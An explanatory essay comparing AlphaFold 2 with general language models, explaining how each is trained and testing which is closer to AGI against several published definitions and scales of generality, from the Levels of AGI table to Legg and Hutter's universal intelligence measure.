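# Specialised scientific AI or general language models: which is closer to AGI, and how generality is judged

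## What are the two kinds of system, and what would "closer to AGI" mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across the range of cognitive tasks. Researchers disagree about the threshold and about which of today's systems is closer to it. One candidate is the specialised scientific model, which learns from data in a single science and predicts or generates things in that science, such as the shape of a protein or next week's weather. The best-known example is AlphaFold 2, from DeepMind (now Google DeepMind). The other candidate is the general language model, which learns from text and computer code and handles many tasks, some well and some badly. The best-known examples are the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

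### How AlphaFold 2 works

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape determines much of what the protein can do. Biologists can read the chain cheaply by sequencing DNA, but finding the shape of a single protein in a laboratory may take months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) described a neural network that predicts the shape of most proteins from the chain alone, a problem that had been open for more than fifty years.

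The network takes the amino-acid sequence of one protein and an alignment, which is a stack of sequences from related proteins lined up position by position. Where the databases have them, it also takes the coordinates of a few relatives whose shape is known. Nielsen (2023) explains in *How is AI impacting science?* why the alignment matters so much. If two amino acids sit far apart on the chain but tend to change together across many species, they are probably neighbours in the folded protein and have had to change together to keep its shape intact. A large alignment therefore contains hints about the protein's shape, even if no laboratory has measured the shape of any of its relatives.

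The network keeps two tables of numbers. One has a row for each related sequence and a column for each amino acid. The other has an entry for each pair of amino acids and comes to represent their relative position in space. Each of 48 successive blocks updates both tables and passes information between them. The designers built some geometry into these updates. If amino acid A is near B and B is near C, then A and C cannot be far apart, so the network updates the entry for A and C using the entries for the other two sides of the triangle. A final module treats every amino acid as a free-floating rigid body, starts them all at the same point, and moves and rotates them into place. The result then goes back through the network for further passes. The network outputs a position for every atom heavier than hydrogen and, for each amino acid, an estimate of how far to trust its placement.

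The training data come from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of structures that laboratories have measured since the 1970s. It held about 170,000 structures at the time, by Nielsen's count. In training, the network predicts a structure, a loss function measures how far the predicted atoms lie from the measured ones, and a procedure called gradient descent adjusts the network's 93 million parameters to reduce the error. Jumper and colleagues got more out of the archive in two ways. They had a trained network predict structures for some 350,000 further sequences, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained a new network on these and the measured structures. They also hid random entries in the alignments for the network to fill in, a technique taken from a language model called BERT. Rothman (2023) points out in *Starting at Go* that the system still depends on decades of laboratory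 work.

The public test was CASP14, the 2020 round of a contest that has run every two years since 1994. Entrants receive the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have not yet published, so they can't look up the answers. Jumper and colleagues report the error as a root-mean-square deviation. They align the predicted backbone with the measured one as closely as possible, then take the square root of the average squared distance between corresponding atoms. AlphaFold's median error was 0.96 ångström, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångström wide. The measure leaves out the worst-fitting 5% of each protein, and Jumper and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes some genuine errors. In a second test, on 3,144 protein chains that appeared after the training data ended and had no close relative in the training set, the median error was 1.46 ångström,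 about the width of a carbon atom.

AlphaFold 2 accepts a sequence and returns coordinates, and cannot take any other request. A biologist cannot ask it why a chain folds as it does, which of two proteins would make the better drug target, or what the literature says about haemoglobin. It also performs poorly on some problems close to its own task. Its accuracy drops substantially when the alignment holds fewer than about 30 sequences, and it is much weaker on proteins that get their shape mainly from contact with other, different chains. For mutated proteins and proteins designed from scratch, Nielsen found the results as of 2023 "all over the place".

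### How developers make a general language model

A language model is first trained to predict the next word, a task that looks more modest than protein folding. Developers split an enormous body of text and code into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If the true next token had probability *p*, the loss is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. Gradient descent then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, just as it does for AlphaFold. Nobody has to label the data because the correct next token is already in the text.

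The model produced by this stage continues text. It may well follow a question with four more questions, since the web is full of lists of questions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe this as a mismatch of objectives, because predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions. To address it, they turned OpenAI's language model GPT-3 into a series of models called InstructGPT, in three steps.

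1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This set had about 13,000 prompts. The step is now usually called instruction tuning.
2. For a set of 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked several of the model's answers from best to worst. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict these preferences by giving each answer a number.
3. For 31,000 prompts with no human answers at all, the language model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning adjusted the language model towards answers that score higher.

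The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred the tuned model 85% of the time. The tuned models could also answer questions about code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages, although such prompts were very rare in the tuning data. This is an example of transfer, in which a system uses what it learned on one task to do another. The tuning also lowered scores on several standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, a loss researchers call negative transfer. To limit it, they had to mix some of the original next-word training back in.

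Developers have since extended this recipe to build reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. This lets the models use more computing power on a question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that this particularly improves performance in mathematics, coding and science. Much of their training is again reinforcement learning, but the reward often comes from a check, such as whether code passes its tests, instead of from a human preference.

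Software around the model lets a chatbot today search the web, run programs and call other AI systems. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should therefore test the whole system, including its tools. They admit that this has an awkward consequence, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator, because the intelligence that a test attributes to a model then depends on its harness, the software that manages its inputs, memory and tools.

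### What the two share and where they differ

AlphaFold and chatbots are both neural networks trained on data by gradient descent. Both use attention, a mechanism that weighs each part of the input against the others and that worked well in language processing before protein researchers adopted it. AlphaFold has more knowledge built in, and Jumper and colleagues credit its physical and geometric design for how much it learns from limited data. A later experiment supports this. Researchers retrained OpenFold, an open-source near-copy of AlphaFold 2, on 10,000 structures, and according to Nielsen it performed about as well as the version trained on the full archive.

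The two kinds of system differ in their training data. Each entry in the Protein Data Bank is an expensive measurement of one sort of object, recorded in a standard format. Language models are trained on text people have written, which includes worked sums, legal arguments, recipes, software and many errors. Whether that variety explains the breadth of language models is a separate question.

The two kinds of system also differ in what people can ask them to do. AlphaFold 2 always takes a protein sequence and returns a set of coordinates, and its designers settled both formats before training began. A language model in its basic form also has a fixed type of input and output, but the type is text, and people can write nearly any request as text. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors sort the prompts that customers sent to OpenAI. Of these, 45.6% asked for a piece of writing, 12.4% were open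 questions, 11.2% were brainstorming and 8.4% were chat, with smaller shares for rewriting, summarising and classifying. One of their sample prompts asks for a story in which a bear goes to the beach and makes friends with a seal, a task for which nobody had trained a separate model.

Users can try a chatbot on an open-ended range of tasks, but only testing will show how many it does well. For example, anyone can paste in an amino-acid sequence and ask for the protein's atomic coordinates, but the numbers it returns may be worthless.

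### The term AGI, and two things it runs together

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in a 1997 paper about weapons, Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud used it for AI systems that rival the human brain, reason with general knowledge, and could do any industrial or military work that would otherwise need a human mind, from running a mine to planning a battle. In his view, they need not be conscious so long as they could replace people. AI researchers later arrived at the term independently. According to Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book in about 2002 with the provisional title "Real AI", and he asked friends for something less controversial. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". (Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, date this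 to 2001.) The book came out in 2007. Its definition required a system to learn to solve problems it did not know about when it was created, which Gubrud's definition had not spelled out.

Generality, or breadth, is the range of tasks that a system can do or learn. Performance, or depth, is how well it does a given task, usually compared with people. *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser's September 2026 article in *Scientific American*, contrasts pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but could barely form a sentence. Goertzel has reservations about the word "general", because every real system will be better at some problems than at others. Some systems are still more general than others, though, and he distinguishes a system's generality from its intelligence.

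Combining performance and generality into one number can mislead, as an invented example shows. Suppose a thousand tasks are each scored so that a skilled adult gets 100. A calculator that gets 100,000 on ten arithmetic tasks and zero on the other 990 averages 1,000, ten times the adult's score, which is absurd as a measure of general intelligence. Counting the tasks on which a system reaches a minimum score gives the calculator only 1%, whether the minimum is 30 or 100. An early chatbot might reach 30 on several hundred tasks but 100 on hardly any. The result therefore depends on the choice of tasks and the minimum score. This is one reason the 2023 "Levels of AGI" framework grades performance and generality separately, and one reason OpenAI could suggest in September 2026 that AGI may have arrived while other researchers denied it.

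### Three meanings of "closer"

Even with the list and the bar settled, "closer to AGI" is ambiguous. It can mean any of the following, and later sections test each:

- closer by score: the system does better today on a scale of generality;
- closer by descent: its design is the ancestor of a later AGI;
- closer by effect: it makes AGI arrive sooner, whatever that AGI turns out to look like.

Closeness by score is the easiest to work with. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses this sense, treating progress as a rise in a system's expected performance over all computable tasks, or over some other very broad set. Burnell and colleagues propose a more practical version. They would test a system on ten cognitive faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, and measure what share of a sample of adults it outperforms on each. AlphaFold 2 could not take most of these tests because there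 is no format in which to give them to it. The chatbot is ahead here, and would be on almost any list of tasks that was not mostly about proteins. This makes it closer to AGI than AlphaFold 2, but not necessarily close, because Burnell and colleagues think that a significant weakness in even one faculty would probably leave a system unable to do some real-world tasks that most people can do.

It is much harder to judge which kind of system AGI will develop from, because AGI does not exist yet or, if OpenAI is right, has only just appeared. METR's *AGI*, a short overview from a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes a disagreement among researchers. Some expect a few more years of scaling, meaning more computing power, data and parameters, to produce AGI, while others think it needs fundamentally new approaches. If scaling is enough, the chatbot is the obvious starting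 point. Otherwise, AGI may develop from a different kind of system, even if chatbots are the highest-scoring systems today.

AlphaFold, rather than the chatbot, might turn out to be the ancestor of AGI. The AI researcher Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would have read far less. AlphaFold 2 fits that description better than a chatbot in one respect, because it learns a lot from few examples. If a future AGI learns mostly from measurements of the physical world, with a good deal of structure built in, AlphaFold would be closer to it by descent, though the chatbot would still be closer by score. The weak point is that AlphaFold's ability to learn from few examples depends on geometry that its designers supplied, and rules about triangles of amino acids don't help with an unrelated task such as drafting a contract. Some ideas have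 also passed from language models to AlphaFold, including attention and fill-in-the-blank training.

As for effect, METR singles out the automation of AI research as the route. A chatbot that writes and debugs code can help with that directly. AlphaFold has had a very large influence on biology. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports that measured structures covered 17% of the amino acids in human proteins before AlphaFold, and presents AlphaFold's predictions for nearly all human proteins. By 2023 DeepMind had released 215 million predictions covering many species. It is hard to see how this work brings AGI closer, except perhaps because its fame draws money and people into AI.

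But in this sense, a system can be closer to AGI without being broad. A narrow program that only designed faster AI chips might bring AGI forward more than a chatbot would, even though it would score near zero on any scale of generality. A chatbot could also be closer in some senses but not others. If language models one day do enough AI research to find a quite different architecture, and that architecture leads to AGI, the chatbot will have been closer by score and by effect, but it will not have been AGI's ancestor.

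## How do scales of breadth and skill rank the two?

Which type of AI scores closer to AGI depends on the scale used, and scales combine breadth and depth in different ways. One of the most cited comes from a Google DeepMind paper, *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which reviewed nine existing definitions of AGI and drew up six principles for a better one.

1. Judge what a system can do and ignore how it does it. It need not think like a person or be conscious.
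2. Count both generality and performance.
3. Count cognitive tasks and leave out physical ones. Include metacognitive tasks, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help.
4. Ask what a system could do, whether or not anyone has put it to work.
5. Test it on tasks that people value in real life, even if these are harder to score automatically.
6. Describe stages on the way to AGI instead of a single finishing line.

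AlphaFold 2 is at a disadvantage if a general system must be able to learn new skills, because nobody can give it a new kind of task. Morris and colleagues include awareness of one's own limits among metacognitive abilities, and AlphaFold 2's confidence estimates are at most a trace of that awareness.

### The Levels of AGI table

The framework has two columns, narrow and general, and five levels of performance above "No AI". Morris and colleagues filled in the examples in September 2023.

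| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri and other voice assistants | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
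| 4. Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, the chess program Stockfish | None |

The percentiles refer only to adults who have the skill in question, so a system's English prose is compared with that of people who are fluent and literate in English. Morris and colleagues place AlphaFold at Level 5 because they judge that it predicts protein structures better than the world's top scientists. The comparison is slightly odd, because scientists don't normally work out a protein's shape in their heads, and AlphaFold competed against other prediction methods at CASP14.

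In the table by Morris and colleagues, artificial superintelligence is the cell that is both general and superhuman. AlphaFold is one column away from it and the chatbots of 2023 are four rows away, so AlphaFold is nearer if moving from narrow to general counts as fewer than four rows. The chatbots are only one row below Competent AGI, the level that Morris and colleagues think best matches most earlier ideas of AGI. AlphaFold is nearer to that level only if moving from narrow to general counts as less than one row and its performance above the Competent level adds no distance. The framework doesn't set how many rows that move is worth, or make the rows equal in size.

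A general system's level is the performance it reaches on most cognitive tasks, though it may do better on some. Morris and colleagues rated 2023 chatbots as Emerging because, although they were Competent at short essays and simple code, they were only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. By the same rule, AlphaFold would have no general level, since it cannot attempt most of the tasks. It would have to outperform everyone at most cognitive tasks to move from the narrow to the general column along the table's bottom row, a much larger change than the single step shown there.

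So the rule puts the chatbot ahead, but it is unfinished. Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks belong on the list, what share of them a system must pass, and whether some should be required. They expect the share to be very high but below 100%, since people are generally intelligent yet fail at some things. They did not build a test, and they describe their placements as approximate. Their ratings of chatbots also predate several generations of models.

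### Grades between narrow and general

The Levels framework has only two columns for generality, so it classes both a program that plays one game and a car that drives itself around a city as narrow. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, call the framework a valuable starting point but argue that generality comes in degrees, and that anyone who wants to forecast a system's effects needs to know how general it is. Their scale has five grades of generality, plus a G.0 below them for systems that can do nothing in any domain.

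- G.1: the system masters one task, such as a single game, and cannot carry the skill over to even closely related domains.
- G.2: it masters a group of closely related tasks, such as board games.
- G.3: it works successfully in several domains that need different cognitive abilities, for example linguistic, logical and creative ones.
- G.4: it works successfully in the majority of human cognitive domains.
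- G.5: it can do every human cognitive task.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put AlphaGo at G.1 and a Waymo self-driving car at G.2, because driving combines related tasks. They put ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at G.3. They did not grade AlphaFold, but G.1 seems the best fit because it has trouble with problems closely related to its one task, such as those involving mutated proteins.

The finer scale places a specialised scientific model and a chatbot further apart, with neither at the top. But it is still coarse in the range where language models have been improving. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which could use tools such as a web browser, the same generality rating as ChatGPT-3.5, although they rated it higher on all three of their other scales, which cover autonomy, influence on the world and the complexity of goals.

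The required standard of performance also seems to drop at the higher grades. A system needs "mastery" for the two lowest grades, but from G.3 it only has to operate successfully, and ChatGPT-3.5 had not mastered most of what it could attempt. If G.3 required mastery in several domains, ChatGPT-3.5 would probably not qualify for any grade, while AlphaFold would stay at G.1. Dividing breadth into smaller steps therefore doesn't settle how much depth a gain in breadth is worth.

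### Ten abilities and one percentage

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It breaks this down into ten broad abilities taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists built that theory by giving people many different tests, looking for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well, and treating each group as a sign of an underlying ability. To combine the ten abilities into a single percentage, Hendrycks and colleagues chose to weight each at 10%, with a total of 100% meaning AGI.

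| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a competition problem in algebra | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that satisfies several constraints | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list and reverse it | 2% | 4% |
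| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Multiply three small numbers quickly | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

Each ability breaks down into smaller ones, each with a pass mark. For example, a system gets the two points for science if it earns the top grade in American advanced school exams in at least two of physics, chemistry and biology. Skill beyond the pass mark earns no extra points. GPT-5 has all ten points for mathematics, and a system that could also prove new theorems would score the same. Because of this cap, no system can reach a high total on arithmetic alone, as the hypothetical calculator did.

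Hendrycks and colleagues did not score AlphaFold, but the descriptions of their tests suggest that it would get 0%. AlphaFold 2 cannot read a question about history or biology, hear a tune or look at a maze. It also cannot take the visual reasoning tests, because they use pictures of shapes to rotate or fold, although it does handle three-dimensional geometry. Long-term memory storage requires a system to keep new information from recent experience, and AlphaFold's parameters do not change as people use it.

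AlphaFold scores zero on all ten abilities, so GPT-5 would stay ahead however they were weighted. AlphaFold could lead only if protein-structure prediction were added to the list. If AlphaFold got full marks for it and GPT-5 got none, and the original ten abilities shared the remaining weight equally, AlphaFold would overtake GPT-5 only when protein-structure prediction made up more than about 36% of the total. (The break-even weight *w* satisfies *w* = 0.57 × (1 − *w*).) For GPT-4 the figure is about 21%. Few people would accept a definition of general intelligence that gave protein folding even a fifth of the marks.

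A zero on this scale is not very informative, though. AlphaFold and a thermostat would both score zero, and doubling AlphaFold's accuracy would not change its score. Some zeros also reflect the formats a system accepts. Of the 30 points that separate GPT-5 from GPT-4, ten come from visual and auditory processing, where GPT-4 scored zero because, as tested, it could not take in images or sound. New formats alone would not help AlphaFold. Even if engineers attached a program that turned speech or text into numbers, AlphaFold could not answer a question about the Congress of Vienna.

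The ranking depends more on the decision to add up the scores for each ability. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power, and they warn that a system with a score of 90% and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia. If we took the engine comparison literally and judged each system by its lowest score, GPT-5 would tie with AlphaFold, because GPT-5 scores zero on memory storage. That seems too harsh as a measure of progress, because it treats a system missing one of the ten abilities the same as a system missing all ten. But the comparison is a fair warning against reading 57% as "more than halfway". Developers often work around the missing memory by including a very long text in the model's input, but Hendrycks and colleagues say this takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience.

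The 57% score is also for a model from 2025. In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the score is a poor guide to the progress of today's language models.

### General intelligence without perfection

Some researchers think that the gaps in a language model's abilities matter much less. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment article in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes. All four work at the University of California San Diego, in philosophy, linguistics, computer science and data science. According to an account of the article by Erika Johnson of the same university, they judge intelligence by its breadth (abilities in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning) and its depth (strong performance within those domains).

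Chen and colleagues argue that general intelligence does not require perfection, since even experts make mistakes in their own fields, or mastery of every task, since nobody has that. A system also need not work like a human brain or surpass human beings. They therefore compare a language model with one ordinary person, and conclude that if individual people have general intelligence, so do current language models.

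Chen and colleagues then assess the evidence in three tiers, much as one might judge a person. The lowest is roughly the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in a written conversation. Another group at the university found in March 2025 that judges identified GPT-4.5 as human 73% of the time, more often than they did actual humans. The expert tier includes gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several domains. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few people ever make. They hold that the best language models have reached the first two tiers.

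AlphaFold fits these tiers badly. It fails the lowest tier because it cannot hold a conversation, yet its breakthrough on protein structures is closer to the top tier than most people get. The tiers rank depth in systems that are already broad. Skipping the lower tiers does not make a system generally intelligent, and AlphaFold clearly lacks breadth.

In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that chatbots were already AGIs because they could discuss so many topics and do so many tasks. Morris and colleagues replied that breadth must come with performance, and that a model which writes code or does sums unreliably does not perform well enough. Olympiad medals weaken that reply, but it still has some force because the medals come from a few fields in which answers are easy to check.

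Chen and colleagues also answer the objection that language models invent facts. According to Johnson, they point out that people have false memories and biases too. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a single error disqualifies a system, but a weaker one to complaints about how often errors happen. GPT-5 got none of the four points that Hendrycks and colleagues award for avoiding invented facts. The two groups could also agree on the facts about a system's memory and still judge the system differently. Most of us would call a person with severe amnesia intelligent if they reasoned well, but that person would fall short of the versatility of a well-educated adult, which is the standard Hendrycks and colleagues set.

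In a later reply in *Nature*, *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) argues that the known mechanism by which language models generate text is enough to explain their behaviour, so there is no need to infer understanding or intelligence. He does not think AGI is impossible in principle, but he argues that researchers would need evidence of cognitive behaviour that the mechanism alone cannot fully explain to establish it.

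Vannacci's test concerns processes, which Morris and colleagues deliberately exclude, and it is very hard to meet because a program's mechanism produces everything the program does. If neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, the same reasoning would seem to remove the evidence for human intelligence as well. It is also unclear whether researchers understand the mechanism in the relevant sense. Leon Bergen, one of the four authors, told Johnson that researchers have built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded. Knowing that a model predicts the next token does not explain how it gets a proof right. In any case, the test would not separate language models from specialised systems, since AlphaFold's behaviour also comes from a network that its designers described in full.

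*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, disputes some details of Chen and colleagues' article but objects more to the question itself. It also points out that the article slips from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", which matters because many definitions of AGI are far more demanding. Any healthy adult has general intelligence, but no adult can do most of the jobs in an economy. A language model could therefore match a person's general intelligence in the everyday sense and still fall well short of what some companies mean by AGI.

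### Economic value and the full range of human cognition

OpenAI, one of those companies, defines AGI in its 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues like the emphasis on what a system can do, and they note that economic value can be measured. But they point out that some abilities people associate with intelligence, such as emotional sensitivity, have no clear price. They add that economic value might understate the abilities of a system that law or custom bars from a job it could do. They match OpenAI's definition to Exceptional AGI on their own scale, two levels above Competent.

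AlphaFold would do poorly by this definition because predicting protein structures, however valuable, is a tiny part of what people are paid to do. A language model comes closer to AGI because it can help with a much larger share of paid work, though this does not show that it is close. The definition requires a system to outperform people, not just help them, and a model that needs step-by-step supervision would not meet the charter's demand for a high degree of autonomy.

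The word "most" makes this a measure of breadth, since money alone is a poor sign of generality. Hendrycks and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft have treated AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, and they object that a narrow technology such as the iPhone can earn billions. A specialised scientific model that found enough profitable drugs might pass this test even if it couldn't read a sentence. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed giving an AI $100,000 to see whether it could turn the money into $1 million within a few months. A good trading program might manage that even if it could do nothing else.

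Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, says AGI must cover the full range of human cognition. This is stricter than requiring "most tasks", because a system fails if it lacks even one ability. The ten-faculty test that his colleagues Burnell and others proposed suits this standard because it shows each weakness separately. AlphaFold covers hardly any of the range. A chatbot covers much more, but gaps like those Hendrycks and colleagues found in GPT-5 would disqualify it too.

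### Different verdicts, the same order

These definitions disagree about whether language models are AGI. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used five families of definition to check the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only a definition based on performance alone supported the claim. The Levels framework, the ten abilities and definitions based on learning new skills did not, and the economic definitions gave no clear answer without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the exercise is more an illustration than a test of how much the answer depends on the wording. Better measurements alone may not end the disagreement if, as he argues, the definitions measure different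 quantities.

The criteria agree much better on whether AlphaFold or a language model is closer to AGI. The language model ranks higher unless a criterion has no way to weigh breadth against skill, counts only the weakest ability, or excludes both kinds of system. This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because most of the criteria share the assumption that a system is general if it covers a wide range of what people can do, and AlphaFold was bound to rank lower on any such list. The table gives each source's latest rating of a language model. Every entry for AlphaFold except the first is an inference.

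| Criterion | AlphaFold 2 | Language model | Closer to AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the Levels table (Morris and colleagues) | Superhuman, narrow | Emerging, general (chatbots of 2023) | Undecided without an exchange rate |
| Level reached on most cognitive tasks (Morris and colleagues) | No general level | Emerging (chatbots of 2023) | Language model |
| Grade of generality (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel) | G.1 | G.3 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | Language model |
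| Sum of ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | 0% | 57% (GPT-5) | Language model |
| Weakest of the same ten abilities | 0% | 0% (GPT-5) | Tie |
| Breadth and depth without perfection (Chen and colleagues) | Fails on breadth | Generally intelligent | Language model |
| Behaviour that the known mechanism cannot explain (Vannacci) | No evidence | No evidence | Tie |
| Most economically valuable work (OpenAI) | A tiny share of paid work | A larger share, often with supervision | Language model |
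| Full range of human cognition (Hassabis) | Hardly any of the range | Much of the range, with gaps | Language model |

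## Can generality be measured by how a system learns?

Measuring generality with a list of human tasks almost guarantees that AlphaFold will rank below a chatbot. Some researchers instead judge a system by how well it handles problems that neither it nor its designers have met. Goertzel's early definition of AGI was similar, since it required a system to solve problems unknown when it was created. AlphaFold still does badly on this criterion, though for a different reason, and the case for language models becomes harder to make.

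### Every environment a computer could produce

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that would apply equally to a person, a dog and a program. Drawing on experts' definitions, they defined it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their mathematical version, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. Nobody tells the agent the rules or the goal, so it has to work them out as it goes, and an agent that learns quickly usually collects more reward. In one example, a playground slide, the agent gets a small reward for resting at the bottom, nothing for climbing, and a much larger reward for sliding down, so an agent that looks only one step ahead prefers to stay at the bottom.

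The universal intelligence of an agent is its expected reward in every environment, weighted and added up:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence.
- μ is a single environment, with its goal included.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer program could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
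- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed reference computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but that answer would be wrong on an intelligence test. Legg and Hutter's weighting rewards agents that make the simpler guess.

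For example, an environment of complexity 3 has a weight of 1/8, and one of complexity 10 has a weight of 1/1024. A specialist that collects all the reward in the complex environment and none in the simple one scores 1/1024. A mediocre agent that collects half the reward in the simple environment and none in the complex one scores 1/16, which is 64 times as much. It would still outscore the specialist if it collected only 1% of the reward in the simple environment.

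Legg and Hutter reach the same verdict on Deep Blue, the chess computer. They compare it with a very basic learner that keeps a table of how well each action has worked after each observation. The learner takes the action with the best record 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise. It plays chess very badly, but it ranks above Deep Blue because it finds something to exploit in a great many environments. AlphaFold would presumably rank below the table learner too. Any program that describes protein folding must contain either a good deal of physics or a large store of measurements, so the protein-folding environment has a tiny weight, and AlphaFold can do nothing in the others. A chatbot can at least take part in many of them if somebody writes the observations out as text.

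Nobody can say by how much the chatbot would win, because K cannot be computed. Finding a short program for an environment doesn't prove it is the shortest, and there is no general way to rule out all the shorter candidates, some of which run for ever. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, concede that this makes a practical test difficult. Legg and Hutter had suggested estimating Υ by generating random programs to serve as environments and weighting an agent's score in each by the program's length. The estimate would have the usual sampling error.

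Another problem is that the measure depends on the choice of reference computer. If the computer had a single short instruction for protein folding, AlphaFold's environment would be simple and would therefore get a large weight. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the computer can change which of two agents ranks higher. They propose allowing only simple computers and expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, but they had no elegant solution.

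*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) approves of judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. This objection matters because, if there were no special reason to give simple environments a large weight, the specialist in the example could score higher.

Even a perfect calculation of Υ might not show how close a system is to AGI. Legg and Hutter suspect that people may not score very highly, because much of the brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses. A system could therefore beat people on Υ without matching them at the tasks people do.

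### How far a system gets, and how evenly

Υ is also a single number, so it mixes how much an agent can do with how evenly it does it. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) separates the two. It plots the share of problems that an agent solves, ψ(*h*), against their difficulty, *h*.

Capability, Ψ, is the area under this curve. *M* is the same area calculated with each success multiplied by its difficulty. The spread is *S* = √(2*M* − Ψ²), and generality is 1/*S*. The spread is zero when the agent solves every problem up to some difficulty and none beyond it. For a given capability, the spread rises as the agent solves more of the harder problems and fails more of the easier ones.

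Here are three invented agents with equal capability.

| Agent | Capability | *M* | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything up to difficulty 10 and nothing harder | 10 | 50 | 0 | Infinite |
| Solves half of everything up to difficulty 20 | 10 | 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Solves nothing up to difficulty 10 and everything from 10 to 20 | 10 | 150 | 14.1 | 0.07 |

An agent that solves half of all problems might know half the subjects thoroughly and the others not at all. The metric detects this specialisation without a list of subjects, because the agent keeps failing problems that are no harder than the ones it solves. The metric also has a practical meaning, since if a highly general agent solves a problem, we can expect it to solve easier ones too.

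Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tried this on people, animals and machines. In one test, 48 people and 12 programs had to continue or complete series of letters. Two programs that looked for arithmetic patterns had high capability but were less general than most of the people, because they solved some difficult series that fit those patterns but missed easy series of other types. In a test of recognising distorted pictures, people were more general than any of six neural networks. On a benchmark of simple learning tasks, however, a group of basic learning programs was about as capable as the human group and more general.

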